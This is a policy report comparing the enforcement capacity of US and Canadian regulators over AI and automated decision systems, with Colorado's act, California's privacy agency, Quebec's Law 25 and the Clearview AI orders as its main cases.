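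The administration has responded with the US Tech Force, a plan to hire 1,000 early-career technologists. At a House hearing in January 2026, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, asked how the government could attract them after dismissing so many others. *OSTP Official Lays Out Details on White House AI Initiatives* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, replied that the plan is different because private companies support it. Kratsios added that the administration had kept its proposed AI funding steady while cutting elsewhere. He was defending AI as a research priority, however, and research funding does not pay for investigators at the FTC or the EEOC.

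Companies such as Oracle, Palantir and Meta would lend employees to the government for a limited time and guarantee their jobs when they return. This could quickly bring in people with the skills to build government software. It would suit enforcement much less well, because an investigator due to return to Meta could not credibly examine the algorithms of Meta or its competitors.

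## US states: staff, expertise and cases

Federal agencies have few people who can examine an algorithm, and most state offices seem no better equipped. A few large state offices, especially in California and Texas, have won substantial cases and are hiring technologists. Elsewhere, legislators have sometimes made consumer protection offices responsible for AI without giving them more staff. The clearest example is Colorado, which passed the first broad state law on automated decisions.

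### Colorado's law and the money behind it

Colorado's act of May 2026 covers automated decision systems that materially influence decisions about jobs, housing, credit, insurance, education, healthcare and public benefits. From 1 January 2027, an employer must tell applicants that it uses such a system. If the employer rejects an applicant, it has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the system played. The applicant may correct factual errors in their data and ask for a human review, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Employers and developers must keep records of their compliance for at least three years.

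The rejected warehouse applicant would therefore learn about the software, and most complaints fail at that step. She would then depend largely on the attorney general, because the act gives her no new right to sue, although she can still bring a discrimination claim under older law.

The legislature's nonpartisan analysts estimated the bill's cost eight days before the governor signed it. In *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note*, Armstrong and Vivek (2026) allotted the attorney general's department $46,190 and 0.4 of a full-time position, or about five months of one lawyer's time, to write the rules between July 2026 and June 2027. They allotted nothing for the following year. The department gets no new staff for enforcement, so it will have to use lawyers who already handle other consumer cases.

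Armstrong and Vivek expect the department to rank AI complaints alongside its other complaints about deceptive business practices and to investigate as resources allow. A homeowner cheated by a roofer can produce a contract and a receipt, but a rejected job applicant has only a notice and a suspicion. She has no obvious financial loss, and the state may need a statistician to pursue her case. An office that sensibly ranks complaints by cost and chance of success could leave hers near the bottom of the list for years.

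The analysts also assumed that companies would obey the act and that it would produce very few court cases. They may be right, but the state has not funded anyone to check. The attorney general must report on enforcement each year from January 2028. If the first reports list no cases, legislators will not know whether companies are complying or the department has been busy with other work.

A violation can carry a penalty of up to $20,000, so an employer that failed to notify 500 applicants could owe up to $10 million if a court counted each applicant separately. New York City's hiring law, by comparison, has a maximum fine of $1,500 a day.

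Until 2030, however, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing. A company that corrects it in time pays no civil penalty, though the state can still ask a court to order the company not to repeat it. The attorney general can sue without waiting if the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly, or if the violation cannot be corrected.

A right to cure helps a small office because a warning letter costs far less than a lawsuit. But it also weakens the incentive to comply early, since employers can wait for a warning before complying, and the department will not send many without new enforcement staff.

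### A court order that outlasts the law's start date

Colorado cannot yet enforce the act. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the 2024 version, and the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. On 27 April 2026, a federal magistrate judge's *Minute Order* (Chung, 2026) barred the attorney general from enforcing that version or any replacement passed in the same legislative session. The ban also covers opening an investigation.

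xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's own attorney general jointly asked to suspend the case, partly because legislators were expected to rewrite the act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). The judge did not find anything wrong with the law. The suspension spared the attorney general the expense of defending a statute that might soon be replaced.

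A state can also win the first ruling in such a suit. In March 2026 a federal court refused xAI's request to block a California law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that xAI had not shown it was likely to succeed. The California and Colorado laws raise different legal questions, so the ruling is only weak evidence of how Colorado would have fared in court.

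Under Chung's order, xAI must ask for a preliminary injunction within 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules. The state may then pursue only violations that happen more than 14 days after the court decides on the request. The table gives an example in which Colorado adopts the rules on the last day of 2026 and the court rejects xAI's request three months later.

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| Colorado adopts final rules (assumed) | 31 December 2026 |
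| Companies' duties begin | 1 January 2027 |
| Last day for xAI to request an injunction | 28 January 2027 |
| Court rejects the request (assumed) | 31 March 2027 |
| First day on which a violation can lead to enforcement | 15 April 2027 |
| End of the 60-day cure period, if the state sends a warning that day | 14 June 2027 |

In this example, an employer that hid its screening software from applicants in February 2027 would break the law, but the attorney general could not pursue that violation even after winning in court. Applicants would have had a legal right to notice for three and a half months, but no public office could have enforced it.

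Colorado's rules on automated decision-making and chatbots were still a draft when the state held its public hearing on 26 October 2026. In *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the attorney general had promised a revised version by 23 September, but the interim draft under discussion was dated 6 October. The act that the rules implement takes effect on 1 January only if the attorney general has finished them by then, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026).

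Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology companies, banks and other businesses asked at the hearing for more time to comply. EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules. The department has tried to reassure businesses by promising to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while they adjust. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise is not binding, and asks for a grace period of at least twelve months. Job applicants have a different reason to worry about the promise, since an employer that forgets to send notices would fall outside the department's priorities.

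### Rules that could save investigators work

Colorado's interim draft would make up for some of the state's lack of staff by moving work to companies. Under New York City's hiring law, employers could treat themselves as exempt by deciding that human managers played the main part. Colorado's draft presumes that software materially influenced a decision if its output concerned the applicant, the decision-maker looked at that output and the decision matched it. The employer can rebut this, for instance by showing that a manager independently reviewed substantial information about the applicant.

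The Chamber argues, with some justification, that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. If a recruiter and a program each independently reject 80% of applicants, they will still agree on 68% of applicants by chance (64% rejected by both and 4% accepted by both). The presumption would cover all of those decisions if the recruiter had seen the program's output. But her employer holds the evidence of how she decided, while an investigator would have to reconstruct it from outside. With so few investigators, it seems reasonable to make the employer keep notes.

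Other provisions would give applicants better evidence by requiring employers to name the sources of the personal data they used, including data brokers, and to disclose an applicant's score or rank on request. The Chamber objects that some companies cannot trace every source and that people could use disclosed scores to work out how a fraud-detection model operates. If the attorney general keeps these provisions, applicants could include their scores and the sources of their data in complaints to the state.

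### California's privacy agency

California has a specialist regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy), which enforces the state's privacy law together with the attorney general. CalPrivacy's *Annual Report 2025* calls it the only independent privacy agency in the country. Its budget for July 2026 to June 2027 is $19.7 million, up from $16.6 million the year before, according to the *Administrative & Budget Update* that Chitambira (2026) gave its board in August. Chitambira's February update of the same name lists 53 authorised positions for the year to June 2026, excluding board members and interns, and the new budget adds nine.

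The FTC's budget request assigns 71 full-time-equivalent staff to privacy and identity protection for the whole United States, while CalPrivacy has 53 positions. The figures are not strictly comparable, because CalPrivacy's count includes administrators and the FTC can draw on lawyers from elsewhere in the agency. Still, Bullock's claim that the federal government has "orders of magnitude" more regulatory capacity than the states does not hold for privacy specialists in California.

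Most of CalPrivacy's growth is for work other than AI. Nearly two-thirds of the extra money comes from a fund connected with data brokers, companies that collect and sell information about people they don't deal with directly. The agency runs a website where Californians can ask all registered brokers at once to delete their data, and it spends much of its effort checking that brokers comply. One of the nine new positions is for procurement.

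CalPrivacy also had far more time to write its rules than Colorado's attorney general, who had seven and a half months. It dealt with more than 3,000 comments and held 11 board meetings over several years before it finished regulations in 2025 on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits.

From 1 January 2027, businesses in California must let people opt out of automated decisions on matters such as jobs, housing and healthcare. Companies whose data practices pose significant privacy risks must assess those risks, and by April 2028 they must send the California Privacy Protection Agency a summary and attest that it is true. The agency will then have information about risky systems even if nobody complains, but it will need staff to read the summaries and decide which ones to question.

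CalPrivacy received 12,546 complaints between July 2023 and March 2026. *Enforcement Update* (Macko, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the agency and the attorney general had together brought about a dozen cases under the main privacy law, the first in 2022, and that the agency had brought about a dozen more under the law on data brokers. That is roughly one case for every 500 complaints. The ratio exaggerates the shortfall in enforcement, because hundreds of people may complain about one company and some complaints concern nothing illegal.

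The agency's fines have grown. For 2024 it reported a little over $170,000 in fines from data brokers, according to A&O Shearman's *California Privacy Protection Agency Publishes First Annual Report*. On 3 March 2026 it fined one company, PlayOn Sports, $1.1 million for violating students' privacy. Bloomberg Law's *California Privacy Leader’s Goal* (2026) lists Ford, Honda and the clothing company Todd Snyder among the other businesses the agency has penalised.

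These cases are good evidence that a state agency of about 50 people can investigate large companies and make them pay. They are much weaker evidence that it can oversee AI, because the rules on automated decisions do not bind businesses until 2027. An investigator who can show that a website ignored deletion requests may also not be able to show why a hiring tool gives women lower scores.

CalPrivacy is also trying to depend less on complaints. In early 2026 it hired its first chief privacy auditor and launched a division to review companies' compliance, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *CalPrivacy Director Discusses New Audits Division and Other 2026 Actions to Come* (2026). In August, Chitambira still listed building the audit team as an item for future budgets.

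### Technologists in attorneys general's offices

At least six states were recruiting technologists for privacy investigations by June 2025: California, Texas, Oregon, Connecticut, Minnesota and Delaware. Bloomberg Government's *Privacy Law Enforcement Enhanced By States' Tech Hiring Push* (2025) names these states but gives no headcounts. Macko's presentation lists "research technologists" as part of California's enforcement team, also without a number. Without these figures, nobody can yet compare the states' technical staff with the nine technologists the FTC once had.

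Technologists have already changed some investigations. CalPrivacy's early work relied on reading companies' privacy policies and other online documents, but in the Honda and Todd Snyder cases its staff examined how the companies had set up the systems that handled people's privacy requests. An official at Oregon's justice department says technologists can tell lawyers whether a demand for records is technically feasible. A precise demand is harder for a company to resist, and the answer takes less time to read.

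Oregon modelled its approach on the FTC and the CFPB after seeing their technologists at work. The CFPB had dismissed its technologists four months before Bloomberg Government reported on Oregon's approach. Siegel Singh sees the federal layoffs as an unusual chance for states to hire experienced people. But a technologist who moves from a federal agency to Oregon does not increase the country's total number of public investigators.

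Delaware, with about a million people, shows that a small state can take part. A single technologist there would make a large difference, but the office would lose all its technical knowledge if that person left for industry, and until then nobody could check their conclusions. Some states have set aside money for these jobs, while others are paying for them from budgets that federal lawsuits and other cases have already stretched.

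Large states can hire outside help for a single case. Texas used private law firms in its suit against Meta over facial recognition, which ended in July 2024 with a $1.4 billion settlement. Firms take such cases for the chance of a very large recovery, so hiring them this way is a poor way to pay for a case about one employer's hiring tool. States other than the six that Bloomberg Government named may also be hiring, but those six leave out most of the country.

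### Insurance regulators

State insurance departments have some advantages that attorneys general lack. Insurers need a state licence, and examiners can inspect their records without waiting for a complaint. In most states the insurer pays for the examination. Many departments also employ actuaries, who already review the statistical models behind insurance prices. A single office therefore has the access, money and expertise, much as the FDA does when it reviews a medical device.

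These departments have begun to apply their powers to AI. In 2021 Colorado passed a law barring insurers from using algorithms or outside consumer data in ways that unfairly discriminate. In December 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents the state regulators, adopted a model bulletin on AI. Under the bulletin, regulators expect insurers to keep a written programme for managing their AI systems, and examiners may ask for it and for documents about systems bought from other companies. More than twenty states have adopted the bulletin.

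Colorado's new act leaves much of this field to the state's insurance regulator, the Division of Insurance. Insurers that already comply with the state's insurance rules are exempt from some of the act's requirements, and the division may write further rules on notices to customers. Armstrong and Vivek expected this to add very little work and gave the division no money for it.

Much of what insurance examiners find stays confidential, so it is hard to measure how well their departments use these powers. A department with no public cases may have made several insurers correct their models, or it may have collected policy documents and tested nothing. Insurance examiners also cannot help someone whom an employer or landlord has turned down.

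### What the cases required

Most of the states' best-known AI cases are based on companies' statements, internal documents or written rules. In September 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' conditions for hospital staff. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, meaning its summaries almost never contained serious fabrications. The attorney general concluded this figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but agreed to disclose how it calculates such figures and to tell hospitals about the product's limits.

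Texas could challenge that claim without examining the software, because it only had to show that the advertisement lacked support. Finding the true error rate would take doctors and patients' records. But an investigator with basic statistics can work out that, to be 95% confident that an error occurs less than once in 100,000 summaries, a company would have to check about 300,000 and find no errors. The investigator can then ask how many summaries the company checked, who checked them and what counted as "severe".

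The Massachusetts case against Earnest Operations, a student loan company, came closer to examining a model. Earnest paid $2.5 million in July 2025 to settle allegations about its automated lending decisions. The attorney general objected to a rule that automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status. Investigators could prove these rejections from the written rule alone, as the EEOC did with iTutorGroup's age limit.

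Another allegation required more skill. The attorney general said Earnest's model put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by taking into account the average loan default rate at an applicant's college. To make that argument, someone has to recognise that a variable that doesn't mention race can still sort people by race, and then compare the results for different groups. The state could do this without running the model, because the company's records can supply the variable and the results. The attorney general also alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for such effects, a claim about the company's conduct and files.

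The Earnest case relied on disparate impact, a theory that the EEOC has dropped and the CFPB's leaders have largely abandoned. Massachusetts thus supports the idea of a second enforcer better than New Jersey's new rules do, because it obtained a financial penalty and required the company to change its practices. But this is one case from a well-resourced office, and Earnest settled before a court had tested the evidence.

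The suits against OpenAI will demand much more. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight other states followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The eight allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

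The states could draft much of these complaints from OpenAI's public statements and records of conversations, but winning may take more evidence. To show that the company misled people, they will want internal documents about what its staff knew. They may also need experts to show that the product's design caused harm, by establishing how often ChatGPT behaves this way and whether a different design would have prevented it. OpenAI can afford to contest every step. The suits are therefore the first real test of whether state offices can carry a technically difficult case against a leading AI company to the end.

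So far the states' record looks much like the FTC's. Both levels do well when a company has made a checkable claim or written down an unlawful rule, but neither has often had to show in court that a model without such a rule treats people unfairly.

### How states oversee their own AI

States should find it easier to oversee their own AI systems, because they do not need a subpoena to inspect them. But California compiled an inventory from two rounds of emails and found no high-risk systems in its agencies. The law behind the inventory covers software that assists human judgment as well as software that replaces it, and Siegel Singh lists seven public examples that contradict the state's finding.

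A tool that helps tax staff answer questions, or one that analyses traffic safety, may not be high-risk. But the state's health insurance exchange uses automated document processing to help decide who is eligible for cover, and its unemployment agency uses fraud scores. A mistake in either system could leave someone without medical care or income. The state's technology department could have found both systems with an internet search, so a shortage of AI specialists does not explain the omission.

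Colorado made a similar assumption. The analysts who costed its 2024 act gave state agencies no money because they thought the act did not apply to any existing state system, reasoning that most of those systems followed rules that people had programmed. Since then, many ordinary software products have added generative AI features, and the state's technology office has had to catalogue its systems and assess their risks. Even a carefully compiled inventory therefore goes out of date, because a supplier can add AI to a program the state already owns.

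New York's state comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, audits agencies from the outside. In 2023 he examined a sample of New York City agencies, including the police and the child welfare service, and found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to governing AI. When his office checked again in 2026, the city had only partly carried out the recommendations as of April, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city had written definitions and begun assessing risks, but it still had no complete inventory and no formal process for public concerns. Agencies reported their own tools, and some risk assessments were voluntary.

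The city replied that its annual report in March had documented a record number of algorithmic tools. The increase may reflect better reporting, wider use of AI or both. The city council has also required a new office to assess these tools and take complaints from the public. The office was due by June 2026 and has six positions in the city's budget, but by early September the city had announced nothing more about its work.

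Similarly, DiNapoli found in 2025 that New York State had no effective framework for governing its agencies' use of AI. The comptroller's office has now found weaknesses in how the city governs its own AI, how the city enforces its hiring law and how the state oversees its agencies' use of AI. General auditing skills were enough to find them. However, many of the faults remain three years after the first audit, because the comptroller can recommend changes but cannot make the city carry them out.

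North Carolina helps explain why governments often go no further than keeping inventories of AI systems. For *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) read the state's AI policies provision by provision and interviewed nine members of its AI Leadership Council, five before the council published an AI plan in July 2026 and four afterwards. State agencies must keep inventories of their AI systems and notify people whom those systems may affect. But the policy that requires notice also states that it creates no enforceable right, so someone who never receives a notice cannot use the policy to demand one.

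Council members repeatedly blamed limited capacity. One said that the officials responsible for carrying out the plan were overwhelmed, and that some commitments would take "too much effort and human capacity". Gaikwad and colleagues point out that an existing office can add an inventory to its routine reporting, whereas a complaints process needs new staff and legal authority. The plan tells the state to "realign its existing funding". The member who called the officials overwhelmed said that, as a result, the strategic roadmap contains recommendations, while mandates are in the budget.

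These explanations come from nine advisers who helped shape the plan, and officials may prefer to blame a lack of staff rather than a lack of interest. The researchers also consider other causes, including industry influence and the state's hopes for economic growth. They note that a governor can order agencies to make an inventory, but creating a right to challenge a decision in court requires legislation. Two bills with enforcement provisions have been stuck in committee since 2025, and more staff alone would not have moved them forward.

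Older protections still allow people in North Carolina who lose public assistance to see their case files and appeal to the county, then the state and finally a court. But they have little reason to question the software if nobody has told them about it. The plan recommends telling benefits applicants about AI by March 2027 and, by December 2027, appointing officials to whom agencies can refer problems. Neither recommendation binds an agency unless the state makes it a rule and pays someone to carry it out.

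## Canada: Ottawa and the provinces

Quebec gives people an enforceable right to the notice of automated decisions that North Carolina only recommends. Its privacy regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information (CAI), can also order a company to change its practices and can fine it directly. Canada's federal Privacy Commissioner has more than twice as many staff but can do neither, and must ask a court to compel a company that refuses to cooperate. Even with its stronger powers, the CAI has done little to enforce the new rights, which suggests that legal authority is probably not what oversight lacks most. The CAI has only four full-time investigators.

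### Five commissioners with different powers

Canada has no general AI regulator, so privacy commissioners handle much of the oversight of AI systems that use personal information. The table compares the federal commissioner with those of the four largest provinces.

| Commissioner | Public bodies | Private businesses | Can order changes? | Can fine businesses directly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal | Federal departments and agencies | Yes, unless a similar provincial act applies | No | No |
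| Quebec | Provincial and municipal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ontario | Provincial and municipal | Mainly healthcare providers | Yes | Only under the health privacy act |
| Alberta | Provincial and municipal | Yes | Yes | No |
| British Columbia | Provincial and municipal | Yes | Yes | No |

Ontario has never passed a general privacy act for private business, so its commissioner has no power over most of the province's employers, shops and landlords. Alberta and British Columbia have such acts, but only a court can fine a business under them, and only after a prosecution.

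### What Quebec's Law 25 requires

Quebec passed Law 25 in 2021 to amend its privacy acts for public bodies and private businesses. Since 22 September 2023, an organisation that makes a decision about someone entirely by automated processing has had to tell that person so by the time it announces the decision. If the person asks, the organisation must also disclose what personal information it used and the main reasons and factors behind the decision. The person may correct the information and put their case to an employee who can review the outcome.

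If the rejected warehouse applicant lived in Quebec and software alone had turned her down, the employer would have to tell her so, and she could ask what counted against her. An employer that bought the tool without learning how it works would struggle to answer, so employers have a reason to question their suppliers more closely.

The word "entirely" limits this protection a good deal. If a recruiter looks at the software's ranking before rejecting an applicant, the employer can argue that a human made the decision and that it doesn't have to notify the applicant. New York City's hiring law has a similar gap.

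An explanation given to one person is also poor evidence of discrimination. The employer might tell the applicant that the tool marked her down for a two-year break from work, which sounds neutral and may be accurate. Only a comparison of many applicants would show whether the tool penalises such breaks so heavily that it rejects far more women than men, and Law 25 does not entitle her to that comparison.

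The CAI can fine a business up to C$10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. For the most serious offences, a court can impose up to C$25 million or 4%. Colorado's act has a much lower maximum of US$20,000 per violation, although penalties can add up across many applicants.

Quebec also requires organisations to declare a biometric database to the CAI at least 60 days before they start using it. The regulator received 69 declarations between April 2025 and February 2026, 57 of them concerning facial features, according to the Commission d'accès à l'information's *Étude des crédits 2026-2027* (2026), a set of answers to provincial legislators' questions. It gave written or verbal guidance in about 60 of these cases.

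This rule lets the CAI act before a system harms anyone. In February 2025, the CAI ordered the supermarket chain Metro not to launch a facial recognition system for spotting suspected shoplifters without customers' express consent. In the United States, the FTC acted against Rite Aid over a similar system only after it had allegedly produced thousands of false matches. Quebec has no such declaration rule for hiring software, so the CAI usually learns of faulty screening tools through complaints.

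### Four investigators and a million businesses

The CAI received far fewer staff for Law 25 than it expected to need. In March 2021 it asked for 118 permanent posts and about $12.4 million a year. The government told it to lower the request, and it then asked for 79 posts and $9.2 million. In 2022 the government granted 41 posts and $19.5 million over five years, an average of $3.9 million a year.

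Demand then grew faster than the CAI had predicted. Between fiscal years 2021–22 and 2025–26, complaints rose by 414% and reports of data breaches by 478%. The CAI now admits that its original estimates were very conservative.

The CAI finished 2025–26 with an estimated surplus of $633,653 because the government, to cut costs, had reduced the number of staff the CAI was allowed to employ. A budget increase would not have helped without permission to hire. For 2026–27, the government has also cut the CAI's Law 25 funding from $4.6 million to $4.3 million.

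The next table compares the CAI with the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada. The federal office's budget and staffing figures come from its *2026-27 Departmental Plan* (2026), and its complaint figure comes from a statement to Parliament posted on openparliament.ca.

| | Federal commissioner | CAI |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $37.6 million (planned for 2026–27) | $13.5 million (2025–26) |
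| Staff | 231 FTE (planned for 2026–27) | About 101 employees (March 2026) |
| Complaints | More than 6,000 (2025–26) | 863 (April 2025 to February 2026) |

The CAI does not give a headcount in its answers to legislators, but it reports that eight employees on disability leave made up 7.9% of its workforce, which implies about 101 people. It paid Quebec bar fees for 25 employees, so about a quarter of its staff are lawyers. Neither office's staffing total counts technologists separately, so these figures do not show whether either office could test a hiring tool without outside help.

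Quebec's office is larger relative to population, with about 11 employees per million residents compared with fewer than six at the federal office. But many of the CAI's staff spend their time on disputes over access to government documents, which a separate commissioner handles at the federal level. The CAI estimated that it would receive 4,214 new cases as a tribunal in 2025–26, most of them access disputes.

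Only four employees investigated full-time, in a province with 1,024,273 businesses. A letter or a telephone call can settle many complaints, but even if just one complaint in five needed a full investigation, each investigator would have more than 40 cases a year.

### What the CAI has done with its powers

The CAI carried out ten investigations in 2025–26, seven of them after complaints. Its summaries of these investigations mention no automated decisions, although several give only a general subject, such as collecting personal information. It imposed no administrative penalties and no fines that year, and reported collecting no penal fines in the past five years.

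The CAI's record for the year therefore contains no order or penalty enforcing Quebec's rules on automated decisions. The nearest earlier case dates from November 2022, before those rules took effect. A school authority, the Centre de services scolaire du Val-des-Cerfs, had used an algorithm to predict which pupils were at risk of dropping out. The CAI treated the predictions as personal information and ordered the authority to inform parents. Staff used the predictions to decide which pupils to help, so the rules on fully automated decisions might not have applied even if they had been in force.

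The CAI's power to give orders has been useful in ordinary privacy cases. In May 2025 it ordered Crane Supply, which recorded the inside of its delivery trucks, to keep only the few seconds before and after an incident or stop recording drivers altogether. The company also had to stop recording once the engine was off and delete the footage it should not have kept, and it complied. If the CAI could only make recommendations and the company had ignored them, drivers would have had to wait for a court.

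The threat of large fines may make companies comply even if no fine is ever imposed, but nobody has good figures on how many do. The CAI told legislators that it had no data on whether public bodies were meeting all their new obligations. When legislators asked how many businesses had met theirs, it gave only the total number of businesses in Quebec.

Quebec's stronger powers have therefore produced stronger oversight in a few cases, such as Metro's, but there is little sign of this for automated decisions. More investigators would probably help more than higher fines. The Commission d'accès à l'information (CAI) wants to depend less on the government, which is one of the bodies it oversees. In its five-year review of the law, submitted in May 2026, it asked for its budget and staffing to come under the office that runs the provincial legislature (CAI, 2026).

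### A federal commissioner who can only recommend

The federal commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, also has more work than his office can easily handle. Complaints rose 82% in 2025–26. Those against private businesses rose 109%, according to Lexpert's *Federal privacy commissioner's annual report notes 109 percent increase in PIPEDA complaints*. Meanwhile, the office's planned staff fell from 237 to 231 and its planned spending fell about 2%.

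Temporary funding for clearing old investigations ran out before the office wrote its plan for 2026–27. The government later extended that funding for five years, but Dufresne warned that without permanent funding the office could not keep pace with technology. In response, he has cut executive posts and is seeking alternatives to full investigations, such as agreements in which a company promises to change. The office aims to take at least 50 proactive steps on serious or widespread problems by March 2027. It also plans to consult the public on a guide to predictive AI, including tools that score job applicants or borrowers.

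The commissioner's legal position is still weak, because he has to apply to the Federal Court if a company rejects his findings. In August 2026, after Google refused to follow his recommendations, he asked the court to make the company remove particular search results, as Global News reported in *Privacy watchdog takes Google to court over 'right to be forgotten' case* (2026).

Such cases can take many years. The commissioner published findings against Facebook in April 2019 over its sharing of users' data with outside apps. He went to court in 2020, lost in 2023 and won on appeal in 2024. In 2025, six years after the findings, the Supreme Court of Canada agreed to hear Facebook's appeal. An AI developer in the same position might have replaced the disputed model several times before a judge ordered any change.

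### Clearview AI and the value of an order

The Clearview AI case shows how an order differs from a recommendation, because several commissioners with different powers investigated the same conduct. Clearview, an American company, copies photographs of faces from websites such as Facebook and YouTube, and its software turns each face into measurements. A customer, usually a police force, can upload a picture of someone and receive matching photographs with links to their sources. By 2023 the company had collected about 30 billion images.

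The federal, Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia commissioners investigated together and reported in February 2021 that Clearview had broken the privacy laws of all four jurisdictions. They recommended that it stop serving Canadian clients, stop collecting images of Canadians' faces and delete the ones it had. Clearview had already left the Canadian market during the investigation. It rejected the other recommendations and claimed it could not carry them out.

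The three provincial commissioners then issued binding orders, which the federal commissioner had no power to do. British Columbia's December 2021 order bars Clearview from offering its service in the province. It also requires the company to make "best efforts" to stop collecting facial images of people there without their consent and to delete those it holds.

Clearview challenged the order and lost twice. In *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)* (2026), three judges of the Court of Appeal for British Columbia unanimously held that the province's privacy act applies to the company, even though it is based in the United States and no longer does business in the province. It was enough that Clearview kept collecting images of the faces of people in British Columbia. *Beyond BC* (2026), a commentary by the law firm BLG, presents the ruling as support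 for applying provincial privacy laws broadly. A province can therefore regulate a foreign AI company that takes its residents' data, at least when the company's connection to the province is this strong.

The appeal also shows that an order shifts the burden of going to court onto the company. Clearview had to persuade the judges that the commissioner had acted unreasonably or exceeded the province's powers. On most of the disputed points, the judges asked only whether the commissioner's reasons supported his conclusions, not whether they agreed with them. A federal commissioner has to prove his case to the court from the beginning.

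Even so, a binding order has not brought quick results. More than four years passed between the order and the appeal ruling. Clearview asked the Supreme Court of Canada in April 2026 for permission to appeal again, and the court's record of the case, *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026), showed no decision by 4 June. In Quebec, no court had ruled on the substance of Clearview's challenge when the Ontario Bar Association's *Scraping the Surface* reviewed the cases.

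An Alberta judge upheld that province's order in May 2025 but found part of its privacy law unconstitutional. The law lets companies use "publicly available" information without consent, but the judge held that its definition of that term was so narrow that it violated freedom of expression. The British Columbia court accepted a similarly narrow definition, under which social media posts do not count as publicly available. Many AI developers train their models on text and images from public websites, so they have a direct interest in which approach prevails.

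The remedy in British Columbia may also be hard to enforce. An order to make best efforts leaves room for argument about what is possible, and the commissioner cannot fine a company that does too little. In an Illinois lawsuit, Clearview had agreed to take steps to stop collecting residents' faces and to block searches of those it held. It told the British Columbia commissioner that it could not do the same there but did not explain why, which the court took as a good reason to uphold the order. Illinois allows people to sue companies for damages over misuse of their biometric data, and the risk of paying many of them may have made Clearview more cooperative in that state.

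### Ontario's rules for public bodies

Ontario's commissioner has investigated a public body's use of AI more directly. McMaster University required some students to take online exams with Respondus Monitor, a program that records them through a webcam and uses AI to flag possible cheating. After a complaint, the commissioner reported in February 2024 that the university was entitled to supervise exams this way but had not told students enough about what the program collected.

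The commissioner also objected that the software company could use students' recordings to improve its products without their consent. The recommendations included getting the company to stop this use, assessing the risks of the algorithm and giving students a way to opt out. To reach these findings, an investigator had to read notices and contracts and understand where the data went. The commissioner did not need to test whether the program wrongly flagged some groups of students more than others, which would have required data from many exams.

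Ontario's legislature passed Bill 194 in November 2024, its first statute on AI in public bodies. Under the bill, the government can require ministries, universities, hospitals and other public bodies to disclose their use of AI, manage the risks and make someone accountable. Almost all the detail depends on regulations the government has to write. The government brought the first parts of the act into force in January 2025, but not those on AI.

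The commissioner, Patricia Kosseim, criticised the bill because it gave no independent body the job of overseeing public bodies' AI and left basic principles out of the statute. The government would therefore write the rules for its own ministries and check whether they had followed them, though it can argue that regulations are easier to update as the technology changes. California's flawed inventory of its own systems shows the risk of having a government check itself.

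Bill 194 strengthened the commissioner's privacy powers. Since July 2025, provincial institutions have had to assess privacy risks before collecting personal information, and the commissioner can review their practices and order changes. If a university adopted similar exam software today, the commissioner could probably do more than recommend changes. However, these powers apply only where personal information is involved and do not extend to private companies.

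The federal government also oversees its own use of AI. A Treasury Board directive that came into force in 2019 requires departments to assess the likely impact of an automated decision system before using it and to publish the results. In cases with the greatest impact, a human must make the final decision. The directive is more specific than Ontario's act, but the Treasury Board, not the Privacy Commissioner, is responsible for enforcing it.

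### Provinces without a private-sector privacy act

Ontario, Manitoba, Saskatchewan and the Atlantic provinces have no general privacy act for private business, so people there depend on the federal act and a federal commissioner who can only make recommendations. A customer in Manitoba who is turned down by a lender's algorithm can complain to the commissioner. If the lender ignores the findings, either the commissioner or the customer has to take the lender to court.

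Job applicants often lack even this protection. The federal act covers employee and applicant records only in federally regulated industries, such as banking, airlines and telecommunications. Someone applying to an Ontario warehouse that serves a local retailer usually could not use the act against the employer, and Ontario's own commissioner would have no power to help.

Since 1 January 2026, Ontario employers with at least 25 employees have had to state in public job advertisements whether they use AI to screen, assess or select applicants. Unlike Quebec's law, this requirement applies even when a human makes the final decision. It does not entitle rejected applicants to an explanation, but they would know about the software and could take a discrimination claim to the province's human rights tribunal.

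Job applicants in Alberta and British Columbia are better protected because both provinces' private-sector privacy acts cover ordinary employers. The acts date from 2003, long before employers commonly used AI to screen applications, but commissioners can apply their general rules on consent and reasonable purposes to new tools, as both provinces' commissioners did with Clearview AI. These rules work well against a company that should not have collected the data, but less well against an employer that collected applications lawfully and then scored them unfairly.

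Since June 2025, Alberta's public bodies have had to notify people when they put personal information into an automated system to make decisions, recommendations or predictions. Alberta's newer rule covers more systems than Quebec's because it also applies to tools that only advise an official.

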